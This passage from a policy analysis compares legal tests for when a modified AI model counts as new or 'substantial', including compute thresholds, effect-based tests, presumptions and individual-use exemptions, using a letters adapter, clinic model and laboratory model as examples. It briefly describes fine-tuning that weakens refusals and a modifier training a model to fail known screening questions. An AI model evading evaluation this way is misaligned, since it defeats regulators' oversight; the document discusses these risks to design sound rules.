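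This is less generous than it sounds, because the provider's duties under EU law continue throughout the model's lifecycle. The provider has to keep its documentation up to date and, if the model has systemic risk, keep assessing and reducing that risk. Under an approval rule, though, the main check happens once, before release. Copying the EU's definition of a model into such a rule would let a provider get a modest model approved and then train it into a far more capable one without a second review. An approval law therefore also needs a limit on the provider's own later training.

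The lifecycle rule covers the letters adapter because the provider trains it. The clinic is a downstream modifier. Keeping the model in-house wouldn't necessarily put the clinic outside the rules, because the European Commission counts some internal uses as placing a model on the market, including those essential to providing a service to others.

The laboratory model is harder to classify. The biology company chooses the problems and the grader, but the training runs on the provider's machines. In a footnote about fine-tuning through a provider's service, the Commission suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor in who counts as the modifier. This suggests the provider is the modifier, in which case the one-third test would not apply to the laboratory model.

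### Calculating compute for the three cases

The letters adapter and the clinic model share a base model that took 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The threshold is therefore a third of that, 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations, which is equivalent to training all the base model's weights on 5 trillion tokens.

Training the letters adapter on 2 million tokens takes about 6 × 70 billion × 2 million = 8.4 × 10¹⁷ operations, or one 2.5-millionth of the one-third threshold. If the provider continued training the adapter on all the letters every night, it would take nearly 7,000 years to reach that threshold.

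The formula overstates the compute needed to train an adapter. It counts four operations per weight per token for adjusting the weights. Two of these carry the error back through the layers, but the other two are unnecessary for the original weights, which are frozen. The true figure is therefore about two thirds as large, or 5.6 × 10¹⁷ operations.

The clinic trains all 70 billion weights on 100 million tokens, which takes 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 1/50,000 of the threshold. Even if the clinic didn't know the base model's compute and had to use the lower fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10²² operations, the limit would still be almost 800 times the compute it used.

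A modifier can also calculate compute from the hardware it used. The European Commission gives the formula

compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × average utilisation

One of its examples uses Nvidia's H100 chip, with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation. The clinic's training would take about 24 chip-hours, and reaching the threshold would take about 1.2 million. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the clinic would spend around $47 and a modifier at the threshold would spend $2.4 million.

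The fallback would replace the unknown compute of the base model, but the biology company would still need the model's number of weights to calculate the compute of its own modification. The provider may not disclose that number either. The company can still work out whether it is near the limit. One pass through its 5,000 problems produces 800 million tokens. Generating them takes two operations per weight per token, and training on them takes six more. The compute for generating them should probably count, because for models with systemic risk the Commission includes the compute used to generate private training data, even when the developer discards some of that data.

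If the base model has one trillion weights and uses all of them for every token, one pass takes about 8 × 1 trillion × 800 million = 6.4 × 10²¹ operations. The company would reach the fallback limit of 3.3 × 10²⁴ after about 520 passes, or in a single pass if the model had about 520 trillion weights. So unless it trains for hundreds of passes, the company can be confident that it is below the limit without knowing the model's size.

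### California's fixed limits

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), set its limits as fixed amounts of compute and money. A new model was a "covered model" if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. Fine-tuning a covered model produced another covered model if it took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. The company that did the fine-tuning then became the developer, with its own duties to write a safety plan and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute figures, but the dollar amounts would have changed only with yearly adjustments for inflation.

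An earlier draft of the bill set a relative limit of 25% of the original compute, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 1047* (2024). The relative and fixed limits are almost the same for a base model trained with exactly 10²⁶ operations, but the fixed limit is stricter for larger models.

In the same analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection criticised the fine-tuning threshold, which left the original developer responsible for every version fine-tuned with less than roughly a third of the original compute. The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee the safety of all these versions. It cited leaked and possibly unreliable specifications showing that GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI said that fine-tuning began to change its models' behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, which the committee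 put at roughly 200,000 tokens. A third of 13 trillion tokens is more than 20 million times that amount. The committee responded by letting a regulator update the threshold as evidence accumulated. Its criticism applies equally to the EU's one-third threshold, and even the letters adapter uses ten times the 200,000 tokens that the committee estimated.

The cost condition was meant to reassure small developers. The blogger thezvi emphasised in *Guide to SB 1047* that, apart from some whistleblower protections, the law would not apply to anyone who spent less than $100 million training a model or $10 million fine-tuning one, and that only another law could change this. This is valuable to a small company because it knows its budget better than its model's capabilities.

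But the price of compute changes. With the H100 figures used above and a price of $2 an hour, 3 × 10²⁵ operations would cost about $34 million, so the compute limit would determine which models were covered. If the price per operation fell by more than about 70%, a company could exceed the compute limit for less than $10 million and stay outside the definition.

The final bill also seems to contain a drafting mistake. It placed duties on original developers for "covered model derivatives", which included copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, but only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, a copy fine-tuned for $1,000 was neither a covered model nor a derivative under that clause, even if the fine-tuning had removed its safeguards. The committee's June version had no cost condition in that clause. Drafters who add a minimum cost to one definition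 should check how it affects the others.

The bill failed after the governor vetoed it in September 2024 (CalMatters, *SB 1047*, 2024), so no regulator or court had to apply these limits.

### Lower limits

Williams and colleagues suggest two lower figures. One is a limit that original developers might have to enforce, either by blocking fine-tuning that used more than, for example, 10% of the original model's compute, or by carrying out extra checks before allowing it. For the 70-billion-parameter base model, that limit would be 6.3 × 10²³ operations.

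The paper's other threshold, for placing duties on the modifier, is 10% of the compute at which the law starts to regulate original models, regardless of how much compute the base model took. If the law regulated original models from 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for modifications would be 10²⁵. The paper describes this as a very high starting point, chosen to avoid regulating too many people at once. Compute would also be only one of several reasons to suspect unacceptable risk.

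The differences between these rules are greatest for the largest models. Suppose the biology company's base took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train.

| Rule | Limit on the modification | Share of the base model's compute |
|---|---|---|
| EU, if the modifier knows the base model's compute | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 33% |
| SB 1047, earlier draft | 1.25 × 10²⁶ | 25% |
| SB 1047, final version (if the cost also exceeds $10 million) | 3 × 10²⁵ | 6% |
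| Williams and colleagues, if regulation starts at 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ | 2% |
| EU fallback for a model with systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.7% |

One pass of the company's training takes about 0.001% of the base model's compute, far below every limit in the table. If the provider told the company how much compute the base model took, the company's limit would rise from the EU's fallback to one 50 times higher, even though the modification would be the same.

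### What compute measures well and badly

A regulator can easily check compute by comparing a modifier's estimate with its cloud bills or machine logs, without seeing any letters or patient notes. The European Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%, so for a base reported at 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, the true threshold could be anywhere from about 1.5 × 10²⁴ to 2.7 × 10²⁴. This uncertainty would matter only to a modifier close to the limit.

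A company can also work out whether a modification will fall under a compute limit before it spends anything, whereas it can only test the modified model's capabilities after making it. Williams and colleagues list ease of measurement as the main advantage of a compute limit, but note that it is somewhat arbitrary and would miss modifications that remove safeguards using little compute.

The experiment on 100 harmless examples shows how little compute such modifications can take. If each example has 400 tokens, training a 70-billion-parameter model on them takes about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ operations, less than one part in 100 million of the EU threshold. A limit low enough to cover this training run would also cover nearly every adapter anyone trains. Improving a model's capabilities often takes little compute too, as the Toolformer example showed.

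A modification can also use a lot of compute and barely change the model. This could happen if a company used reinforcement fine-tuning on problems far too hard for its model.

The clinic's training uses one part in 150,000 of its base model's compute. On the assumptions above, one pass of the biology company's training uses one part in 78,000. A relative limit would treat the two modifications as roughly similar, although the clinic's teaches a model to write patient notes and the company's is meant to improve a frontier model at biological research.

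Limiting the amount of data instead wouldn't solve this. Williams and colleagues mention the amount of fine-tuning data as an alternative for modifiers who can't measure compute. But the biology company supplies only 5,000 problems, while the clinic supplies 100 million tokens, so under a limit on supplied data, the clinic's modification would count as much larger.

### Splitting a modification and adding several together

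A developer can keep each modification below a limit by dividing the work. Suppose three companies modify the 70-billion-parameter base in turn, each using 30% of the compute that went into the version it received. The total rises from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations (6.3 × 10²⁴ × 1.3³), more than double the original, but no company has passed the one-third limit. The second company's modification takes the total past 10²⁵, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The guidelines don't specify whether the "original model" in such a chain is the first base or the version each company started from, and it is unclear which company, if any, would have to notify the Commission.

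As with repeated small gains in capability, the remedy is to measure from the last reviewed version. The second company would then have to count the first company's training as well as its own, and would clearly pass the limit. California's SB 1047 also guarded against coordinated splitting by defining a "person" to include a group of people acting in concert.

A developer could also train several sets of weights separately and combine them afterwards. The European Commission addresses this by including the training of all those weights in the model's cumulative compute. It is less strict about distillation, in which a developer trains one model to imitate another. The developer need not count the compute used to train the imitated model or to generate publicly accessible training data. A modifier could therefore gain a good deal from a model that took a lot of compute to train, while reporting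 little compute of its own.

The opposite mistake is to add together the compute for modifications that are never used in the same model. It would take about 2.5 million letters adapters to reach the one-third threshold, or 3.75 million with the more accurate figure for adapters, but each user's version contains only one. If a law added them together, a provider would lose its exemption once it had enough users, even though no user's model had changed any more than before.

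The EU guidelines leave some doubt about this. A provider has to monitor its compute throughout the model's lifecycle, and the European Commission tells providers to count compute that contributes to "the model's capabilities", but it doesn't explain how to treat adapters trained separately from the same base. If they all counted together, the 70-billion-parameter base would reach the systemic-risk level after about 4.4 million letters adapters, because it is 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations short of that level.

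A workable rule would add up the compute behind each version that a user can run. For a letters adapter, the total would include the compute used each time the provider retrained it, but not the compute used for other users' adapters. Any component that the provider puts into every adapter would count in full towards each adapter's total. If a provider used 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations to build a general programming upgrade and put it in a million adapters, each adapter would be over the one-third limit, however little training the user's letters had added.

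### How far the defence of compute goes

Defenders of compute thresholds can concede most of these weaknesses. The European Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, and is looking for other measures that smaller companies could use easily. For now, a clinic can estimate its training compute by multiplying three numbers, while a proper evaluation of dangerous capabilities would need specialists it doesn't have. The threshold also only determines when a modifier takes on duties of its own, which cover just the modification. It doesn't certify that smaller modifications are safe, and the original provider keeps its duties either way.

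That defence is reasonable where the original provider has to assess risk. The laboratory model's provider probably does, because a frontier model is likely to have systemic risk under the Act. But the clinic's base model took fewer than 10²⁵ operations to train, so unless the Commission designates it as having systemic risk, its developer doesn't have to carry out the Act's systemic-risk evaluations. If the developer released it under a free and open-source licence, it may also be exempt from most of the documentation duties. The clinic's own training is far below the one-third threshold, so the clinic has no duties as a provider of a general-purpose model. Unless the separate rules on high-risk systems apply, nobody would have to test whether the clinic's training had weakened the model's refusals.

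The defence is even weaker for an exemption from approval, because the threshold would decide whether anyone examined the modified model before release. Compute can still be useful as an upper limit on which modifications qualify for the exemption, with other conditions for those below it. That limit could be much lower than one third of the base model's compute without affecting ordinary users. At 1%, or 6.3 × 10²² operations, the clinic could still train on 1,500 times as many notes as it has. Such a limit would exclude a provider that retrained a model on a large scale and called the result customisation. The biology company would be well below the limit, so whether its model qualified would have to depend on what the training had changed.

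## Setting the limit by the effect of the change

The laboratory model would fall below any compute limit, although its training is meant to make a frontier model better at biology. Several laws and bills instead apply new duties when a modification has a significant effect, and they usually call such a modification "substantial". They differ in what has to change: a system's purpose, how a developer offers a model, the weights, or the risk.

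### The EU test for high-risk systems

Article 3(23) of the EU's AI Act defines substantial modification for AI systems, meaning whole products and not only the models inside them. A change is substantial if it meets three conditions:

1. It happens after the system has gone on the market or into service.
2. It was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment".
3. It affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, or it changes the intended purpose that the provider assessed.

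The requirements concern risk management, data, documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The second condition lets a provider use the original assessment to plan for some later changes.

Article 25 determines who is responsible after a change. A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. The original provider is then no longer the provider of that system, but usually has to give the new one information and technical help.

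If the clinic gave a model that had only tidied up notes a standing instruction to recommend treatments, and this new purpose made the system high-risk, the clinic could become a provider without changing any weights. It could also retrain all 70 billion weights on new notes without becoming a provider, as long as the model still only tidied up notes. A compute limit would make the clinic a provider in the second case but not the first, which is the wrong way round if the concern is harm to patients.

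But this test works only where the law has already identified the dangerous uses, and drafting private letters isn't one of them. The laboratory model may be outside the Act, which excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. An American drafter who copied Article 3(23) into an approval law would therefore also need to decide which research uses to cover.

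### Changes in how a developer offers a model

Congress is considering a different definition, which first appeared in June 2026 in a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The draft's sponsors, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, later divided it into separate bills, and the definition appears word for word in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *US HB9925* (2026), lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, so the wording may still change.

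Both texts define a substantial modification as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that "necessitates for such model an assessment of catastrophic risk". They give enabling a new fine-tuning capability, releasing model weights and adding a feature as examples. The model must also be a frontier model, trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

All three examples are things a developer does to its product. Offering reinforcement fine-tuning to customers for the first time is a substantial modification if it calls for a risk assessment. When the biology company uses the service a year later, the provider hasn't obviously changed how it offers the base model. On this reading, the provider assesses the service once, and each customer's version is exempt without a clause about individual users.

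That would suit the letters adapter if its base were large enough for the bill to apply. It would suit the laboratory model less well, because a provider that assessed its fine-tuning service in advance could not have tested the company's unpublished problems. The assessment would be useful only if the provider had tried training on difficult biology problems of its own.

The catastrophic-risk condition also narrows the test. The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with certain weapons, harmful conduct without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. A clinic model that sometimes left an allergy out of a summary could kill a patient and still fall far outside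 this definition. The boundary is reasonable for a law about catastrophes, but qualifying for an exemption based on it wouldn't mean that a modification was safe for patients.

One useful feature of the definition is that a change qualifies if it makes an assessment necessary, whatever the assessment finds. A developer can often tell whether a change needs assessing before knowing the result. Training a frontier model on virology problems obviously calls for an assessment, unlike training it on thank-you letters. The EU definition requires more knowledge, because someone has to determine whether the change affected compliance.

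### How a small change could still count as a new model

The same two texts require a developer to publish a report before or when it deploys a frontier model "that is new or includes a substantial modification". A narrow definition of substantial modification does little to help a modifier whose version counts as new.

The June draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act defines an AI model as the set of weights that defines a particular mathematical function. An adapter changes the function, so a frontier model with a user's adapter is arguably a different model. It would also be a frontier model, because the compute behind it includes the original training run. Read literally, the draft could require a report for every user's adapter on a frontier model.

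The July bill replaced this definition with a reference to a 2020 statute but still doesn't define "new". The bill also uses "substantial modification" in two ways. The formal definition concerns deployment, while the definition of a frontier model counts compute from "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification", which suggests that fine-tuning is always substantial. A court might rely on either passage. A drafter could prevent the dispute by adding one sentence saying that a version made from an existing model is new only if the modification is substantial.

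If the laboratory model did need a report, publishing it could expose the customer's secrets. The FRONTIER Act lets a developer redact its own trade secrets, but doesn't mention its customers'. A developer can delay publishing a report on a confidential deployment only for security reasons, and must still send the report to the Commerce Department. A company that merely wanted to hide a promising drug target from its competitors would have to rely on another law.

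### Who decides that a change is substantial

Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would initially decide whether a model has been substantially modified. A large developer would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including its process for making that decision. "Large" means revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, counting affiliates. Smaller frontier developers would still have to report each substantial modification, but would not have to publish how they identify one.

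A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days from enactment to issue criteria. In them, the Under Secretary would settle most of the difficult questions, such as whether a customer's reinforcement fine-tuning can ever count as substantial. The bill gives almost no direction on these questions beyond the three examples.

Leaving the decision to developers gives them a reason to call modifications minor, because they have to write a report for a substantial modification but can release a minor one immediately. Under the bill, an independent auditor would check every year whether each large developer had complied with its own framework, and fines could reach $1 million per violation for each day that it continues. The audit would find a developer that ignored its own process, but a developer with a lenient process could pass.

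Only "very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also need a licensed organisation to judge whether their measures were adequate and report at least every six months. A modification wrongly classified as minor could therefore be in use for months before an outsider reviewed the decision. This delay matters less under a law that only requires a report than it would under one that required approval.

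### The American AI Security Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. Of the bills with a test for modifications, it comes closest to the approval rule considered here. According to MeriTalk, developers of covered models would have to give the NSA access to each model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. They would have to do this before the first release and again before deploying it after a substantial modification. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

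The review would take up to 30 days and could be extended by another 30. The developer could generally deploy the model only if it carried out the NSA's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy the model anyway.

Press accounts do not explain what makes a modification substantial, and they differ about what the bill covers. When Gottheimer announced the bill in September, New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* described reviews before "new versions" are released. Every adapter is a new version in some sense, so the wording could determine whether the bill requires a handful of reviews or millions. The Commerce Department would write the detailed regulations with the Defense Department and the NSA, and might have to define the term if the bill does not. A drafter should check the introduced text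 before relying on either description.

The definition of "substantial" matters more because modified models can eventually be deployed even if the NSA hasn't finished reviewing them. Suppose the NSA can complete 20 reviews a month and developers submit 50 modified models. Thirty would eventually be deployed without a completed review, possibly including the riskiest ones. If a narrower definition reduced the submissions to 15, the NSA could review them all. A broad definition could therefore reduce scrutiny of dangerous modifications, unless the NSA were allowed to review those first.

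The opposite default, treating silence as refusal, would prevent unreviewed releases, but any backlog would block updates. Even reviews completed on time would cause delays for a model that changes often. If the biology company retrained its model every month and each version waited 60 days, its scientists would always be using a version at least 60 days old.

### California, New York and Illinois

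California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The law doesn't define the phrase, but large developers must describe in their published frameworks how they decide whether a model has changed enough to need a new report. Two companies could therefore treat the same modification differently and both comply.

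New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are similar laws. The Office of Rep. Trahan calls the three "closely related" in its summary of the FRONTIER Act, and the Future of Privacy Forum finds that the duties in the June federal draft largely mirror those in the recent state laws. But the triggers can differ. For example, the RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it in 2025, also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. That rule depended on how a developer had made the model, so no one had to judge whether the result was substantially different. A company that sells fine-tuning nationally should compare the current text of each law.

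These triggers require disclosure, so a mistaken classification does less harm than it would under an approval rule. A provider that wrongly classifies a modification as substantial publishes an unnecessary document, whereas under the American AI Security Act the same mistake could keep a customer waiting for two months.

The state triggers may not last, because the FRONTIER Act would prevent states from imposing new obligations on developers in this area. The Office of Rep. Trahan names the three state laws as examples of what this clause targets. Most cases would then depend on a single federal definition, so its ambiguities would matter more.

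### Changes to the weights

A draft statute by Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, takes a simpler approach by treating anyone who substantially modifies a model's weights as a developer, with a developer's responsibilities. This puts responsibility on a company that is usually easy to identify and that could have tested the modified model.

This test is a poor guide to effect, though, because "substantially" could mean how many weights changed, how far they moved or how differently the model now behaves. If it means the number of weights, the clinic is clearly a developer because it changed all 70 billion, even if its model only learned to abbreviate. The letters adapter might not count as a modification at all, because an adapter leaves the original weights unchanged. The laboratory model might not count either if the provider used an adapter, even though small adapters can match full fine-tuning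 in reinforcement learning.

As under the EU guidelines, it is unclear whether the biology company or the provider modifies the laboratory model. If the law made the company a developer, the company would have duties it could not carry out without access to the weights.

### A hybrid of compute and risk

Hacker and Holweg propose combining a compute threshold with an assessment of risk. They first classify the technical ways of modifying a general-purpose model and the compliance burden each should carry. The classification matters because "modification" can mean anything from a changed setting to extensive retraining, and many of the lighter changes need no detailed analysis.

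The compute part of their test works like the limits in the previous section. The risk part uses a method called consequence scanning to determine whether the change introduces a new risk or amplifies an existing one. The people making a product list its intended and unintended consequences, then decide which they need to prevent or reduce. For the clinic, an intended consequence would be shorter notes, and an unintended one might be that the model copies an old diagnosis into a new patient summary.

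Hacker and Holweg also recommend failure mode and effects analysis, a method that engineers have long used for cars and aircraft. In its traditional form, a team lists the ways a product could fail, scores each from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the three scores to get a priority number. Suppose the clinic's staff rate a missing allergy at 9 for severity and 6 for difficulty of detection. If fine-tuning raises the likelihood score from 2 to 3, the priority number rises from 108 to 162, so the change has amplified a risk.

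Multiplying the scores gives rare catastrophes too low a total. A failure scored 10 for severity, 1 for likelihood and 10 for difficulty of detection gets 100, which is lower than the score for the missing allergy. A regulator that adopted this method for the laboratory model should require a full evaluation whenever severity reaches the top of the scale, whatever the other scores.

A clinic could do consequence scanning in an afternoon, before training and without specialist equipment. However, the method depends on people imagining the right problems. A clinic that did not know fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals would probably not list that risk, so a regulator should supply a standard list of known side effects.

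The outcome depends on whether a law requires both parts of the test or only one. None of the three cases comes near a compute limit like the EU's one-third threshold, so none would be substantial if a modification had to exceed that limit and also increase risk. If either were enough, the laboratory model could count as substantial because of its risk. An exemption from approval needs to treat either one as enough.

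Hacker and Holweg would also use the same definition in product liability law, so that a company that becomes a new provider under the AI Act also becomes a manufacturer under the EU's Product Liability Directive. This would spare companies from applying two definitions, but it would give a modifier another reason to call its change minor, since admitting it was substantial could make the modifier liable for defects.

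### How the tests treat the three cases

The table assumes, as before, that the laboratory model's base took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. The results for the American AI Security Act are guesses about how regulators would apply it.

| Test | Letters adapter | Clinic model | Laboratory model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Not substantial | Clinic becomes a provider if the model gains a high-risk purpose | Possibly outside the Act as scientific research |
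| FRONTIER Act and June draft | Base too small | Base too small | Probably not substantial if the fine-tuning service already existed |
| American AI Security Act | Very unlikely to need review | Unlikely to need review | Likely to need review if the base is covered |
| California's SB 53 | Base too small | Base too small | Depends on the provider's own criteria |
| Ball's draft | Unclear, because the original weights are unchanged | Probably substantial | Depends on the training method and on who counts as the modifier |
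| Hybrid test, if either part is enough | Insubstantial unless tests find a serious problem | Depends on the risk assessment | Probably substantial |

A reviewer has the most reason to be concerned about the laboratory model, but probably only two of the six tests would select it, and both require someone to judge risk. The tests based on deployment, purpose or weights are easier to apply because they don't require that judgement.

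### Judging the effect in advance

A limit based on a modification's effect is awkward to apply because the exact effect is unknown until someone evaluates the modified model, and the exemption was supposed to make that evaluation unnecessary.

The problem is smaller than it first appears, because a provider can run a short automated test after training and release the model the same day if the result is good. The exemption still saves money overall if

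cost of the short test < (1 − share of models that then need a full review) × cost of a full review

If a full review costs $100,000, as in the earlier hypothetical, and one model in ten goes on to a full review after the short test, the test saves money if it costs less than $90,000. If nine in ten go on to a full review, it has to cost less than $10,000. A test of effect is therefore practical when most modifications are harmless and a cheap test can identify most of the harmful ones.

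The law also has to specify which effects count. Fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens refusals, so if any measurable weakening counted as substantial, very few modifications would be exempt. Policymakers would have to decide whether a rise in compliance with harmful requests from 5% to 8%, as in the earlier example, should trigger a review. The decision should probably depend on whether the provider's filters still block the additional answers, which they might for the letters adapter.

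### Presumptions

A presumption lets a regulator start with facts available before training, such as the source of the data, the purpose of the training and who will hold the weights. The law treats the modification as minor or substantial based on those facts until someone produces evidence to the contrary.

The letters adapter would be presumed minor, because it uses the user's own correspondence and stays on the provider's machines. The regulator could overturn the presumption if tests on a sample of adapters showed a serious loss of refusals. The clinic model could have the same presumption for dangerous capabilities, but the clinic should have to show that the model's refusals still work, since no provider is supervising it.

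For the laboratory model, the presumption should instead be against exemption, because the company wants to improve a frontier model's ability in a hazardous field. The provider, which has the weights and the test results, would have to show that the improvement was minor or harmless before using the exemption.

Presumptions based on purpose have two weaknesses. A customer can lie about its purpose, although a provider can check the stated purpose against the problems and the grader. The categories can also be too broad or too narrow. A presumption against all biology would cover a company improving a model's knowledge of wheat diseases, while one limited to dangerous human pathogens might miss abilities that transfer from related work. A drafter could start with a fairly broad category and use a quick test to release harmless cases.

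### Short screening tests

A screening test separates modifications that can go ahead from those that need a full evaluation. Its value depends on how many dangerous modifications it misses and how many harmless ones it flags.

Suppose providers train 2,000 specialist models a year in fields the regulator considers hazardous, and 40 of them have a significant new dangerous capability. A screening test that detects 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would find 36 of the 40 and flag 98 harmless models. The regulator would evaluate 134 models instead of 2,000. But four dangerous models would go into use, and about three-quarters of the flagged companies would be delayed even though their models were harmless.

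The test would catch more of the dangerous models if it flagged models at a lower score. If it found 39 of the 40 but also flagged 20% of the harmless models, the regulator would have 431 to evaluate. At $100,000 each, the additional 297 evaluations would cost about $30 million and find three more dangerous models. That would be worth the money if one of those three might help cause a catastrophe, but not if the worst plausible result was a few bad answers that filters would block.

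These figures are invented, and no regulator could calculate the real ones yet. To estimate how many dangerous modifications a test misses, someone has to fully evaluate a random sample of the models that passed. If the regulator evaluated 100 of the 1,866 passing models in the example, it would probably find none of the four dangerous ones that the test had missed. To check whether the test worked, it would need a much larger sample, or models that researchers had deliberately made dangerous.

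A modifier could also train a model to do badly on known screening questions. The provider should therefore keep some questions secret and change them regularly. This is practical for the laboratory model, which stays on the provider's machines. For the clinic's model, a secret test would require the clinic to let an outside body query it.

### Lists of excluded changes

A list of exempt changes gives users the most certainty. A regulator could exempt saved notes about tone, searches of the user's own files and adapters trained only on the user's own writing, so a provider would know in advance that these needed no approval. The regulator could also list changes that never qualify, such as deliberately removing refusals.

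The entries should describe the data and purpose as well as the technique. "Low-rank adapters" would be a bad entry, because the same method can produce both the letters adapter and the laboratory model. "Adapters trained on a person's letters" is better, though a virologist's letters might contain laboratory methods. An exception for technical material in hazardous fields would cover that case.

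Lists become outdated. One written in 2023 would probably have omitted reinforcement fine-tuning, which OpenAI announced as a customer service in December 2024. Amending a list can also be slow, because every regulation under the FRONTIER Act would have to follow the standard federal rulemaking procedure, which generally requires public notice and time for comments. A presumption or a screening test should therefore cover any technique missing from the list, so that a new technique is neither banned nor exempt merely because the regulator hasn't considered it yet.

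Combining these devices would suit the three cases better than using any one alone. The letters adapter could be on the list, with automated checks of refusals. The clinic could rely on a presumption after passing a short test. The provider of the laboratory model would have to screen it for hazardous abilities, and a poor result would send the model to full review even though it had only one customer.

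## Restricting the exemption to individual use

A drafter who exempts modifications made for one user has to define "one user". The definition could be based on the recipient, the training data, the purpose or the number of copies. The choice matters most for the clinic and laboratory models.

### Five possible meanings

The simplest definition of individual use is that a model is modified for one named recipient. This is easy to check because providers already know which account each adapter belongs to. But if an organisation can be a recipient, a hospital chain with 100,000 employees counts as one. If recipients must be individual people, a clinic with 40 staff would need 40 exemptions for the same weights.

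The law could instead require that the training data come from one person. That would stop a provider from presenting a general upgrade as customisation, but it wouldn't limit who uses the modified model. For example, a novelist could train an adapter on her own letters and let the provider offer it to a million readers.

Limiting the exemption to non-professional use would exclude the clinic and the biology company. The limit would be hard to apply to letter writing, because a self-employed plumber might use the same adapter to write to his sister and to his customers, and the provider couldn't distinguish the two uses without reading the letters.

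A ban on onward distribution would let the recipient keep the model but not pass it on. It should cover sharing access as well as files, since a user who shares a login distributes the model without copying any weights.

A cap on copies has a similar weakness, because one copy on a server can serve any number of users. A cap on users is better, and setting it at five would allow a household to share an adapter. But a provider could still reach a million people by making 200,000 slightly different versions for five users each, unless the law counted near-identical versions together.

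| Meaning of "individual" | Letters adapter | Clinic model | Laboratory model | Letters adapter once posted for download |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One recipient | Exempt | Exempt if the clinic counts as one recipient | Exempt | Not exempt |
| One person's data | Exempt | Not exempt | Not exempt | Exempt |
| Non-professional use | Exempt for private letters | Not exempt | Not exempt | Depends on who uses it |
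| No onward distribution | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Not exempt |
| At most five copies | Exempt | Exempt if it runs on one server | Exempt | Not exempt from the sixth copy |

The laboratory model passes three of the five tests and fails the other two for reasons unrelated to biology. The number of people who use a model is a poor guide to how much harm a single user could do with it. Requiring individual use can therefore narrow an exemption, but it can't replace a test of what the modification changed.

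### When the letters adapter is posted for download

Users can't post an adapter that only the provider holds. But suppose the provider lets users export their adapters, and one user puts hers on a public website. The base model is also available with open weights, so anyone who has it needs only her adapter, a file of about 0.4 gigabytes, to run her modified model.

The same weights now carry different risks. The provider's filters and monitoring no longer apply, so any refusals lost during training now affect what people can get from the model. Strangers can write letters in the user's voice and prompt the adapter for passages it memorised, which may include private details about the people she wrote to.

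If the exemption applies to the weights themselves, an adapter remains exempt after someone posts it publicly. It would be better for the exemption to depend on how the user receives the model, so that making the adapter public ends the exemption. Even then, a regulator could get the website to remove the file but couldn't recover copies that people had already downloaded.

It therefore makes sense to act before export. The law could let a provider release the file only after testing the adapter without the provider's filters, as a careful provider would already have done. The clinic has no export step at which the law could require this test, because it holds its model from the start and an employee could copy it onto a portable drive.

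### The personal-use exclusion in the EU's AI Act

The EU AI Act already contains a narrow exclusion for private individuals. Article 2(10) removes the obligations of "deployers who are natural persons" when they use an AI system in a "purely personal non-professional activity". Article 3 defines a deployer as a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, and it already leaves out personal non-professional use, so Article 2(10) largely repeats the definition.

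The exclusion covers the person writing letters at home, but not the provider, even if the provider charges nothing. The clinic and the biology company can't rely on it either, because they use their models professionally. EU rules on data protection, consumer protection and product safety still apply.

If an American drafter copied Article 2(10) into an approval law, the exemption would cover the user, but such laws usually require the provider to get approval. The letters adapter would therefore still need approval before its user could have it.

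The exclusion doesn't clearly settle what happens when the user posts her adapter, since she is then supplying a model as well as using one. However, the Act treats a model as made available on the market only if someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity, so a person who posts an adapter as a hobby may have no duties as a provider. The adapter's training compute is also far below the one-third threshold for modifiers. Quite possibly nobody would acquire new duties under the Act, even though thousands of people could use the adapter.

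### Custom medical devices in the United States

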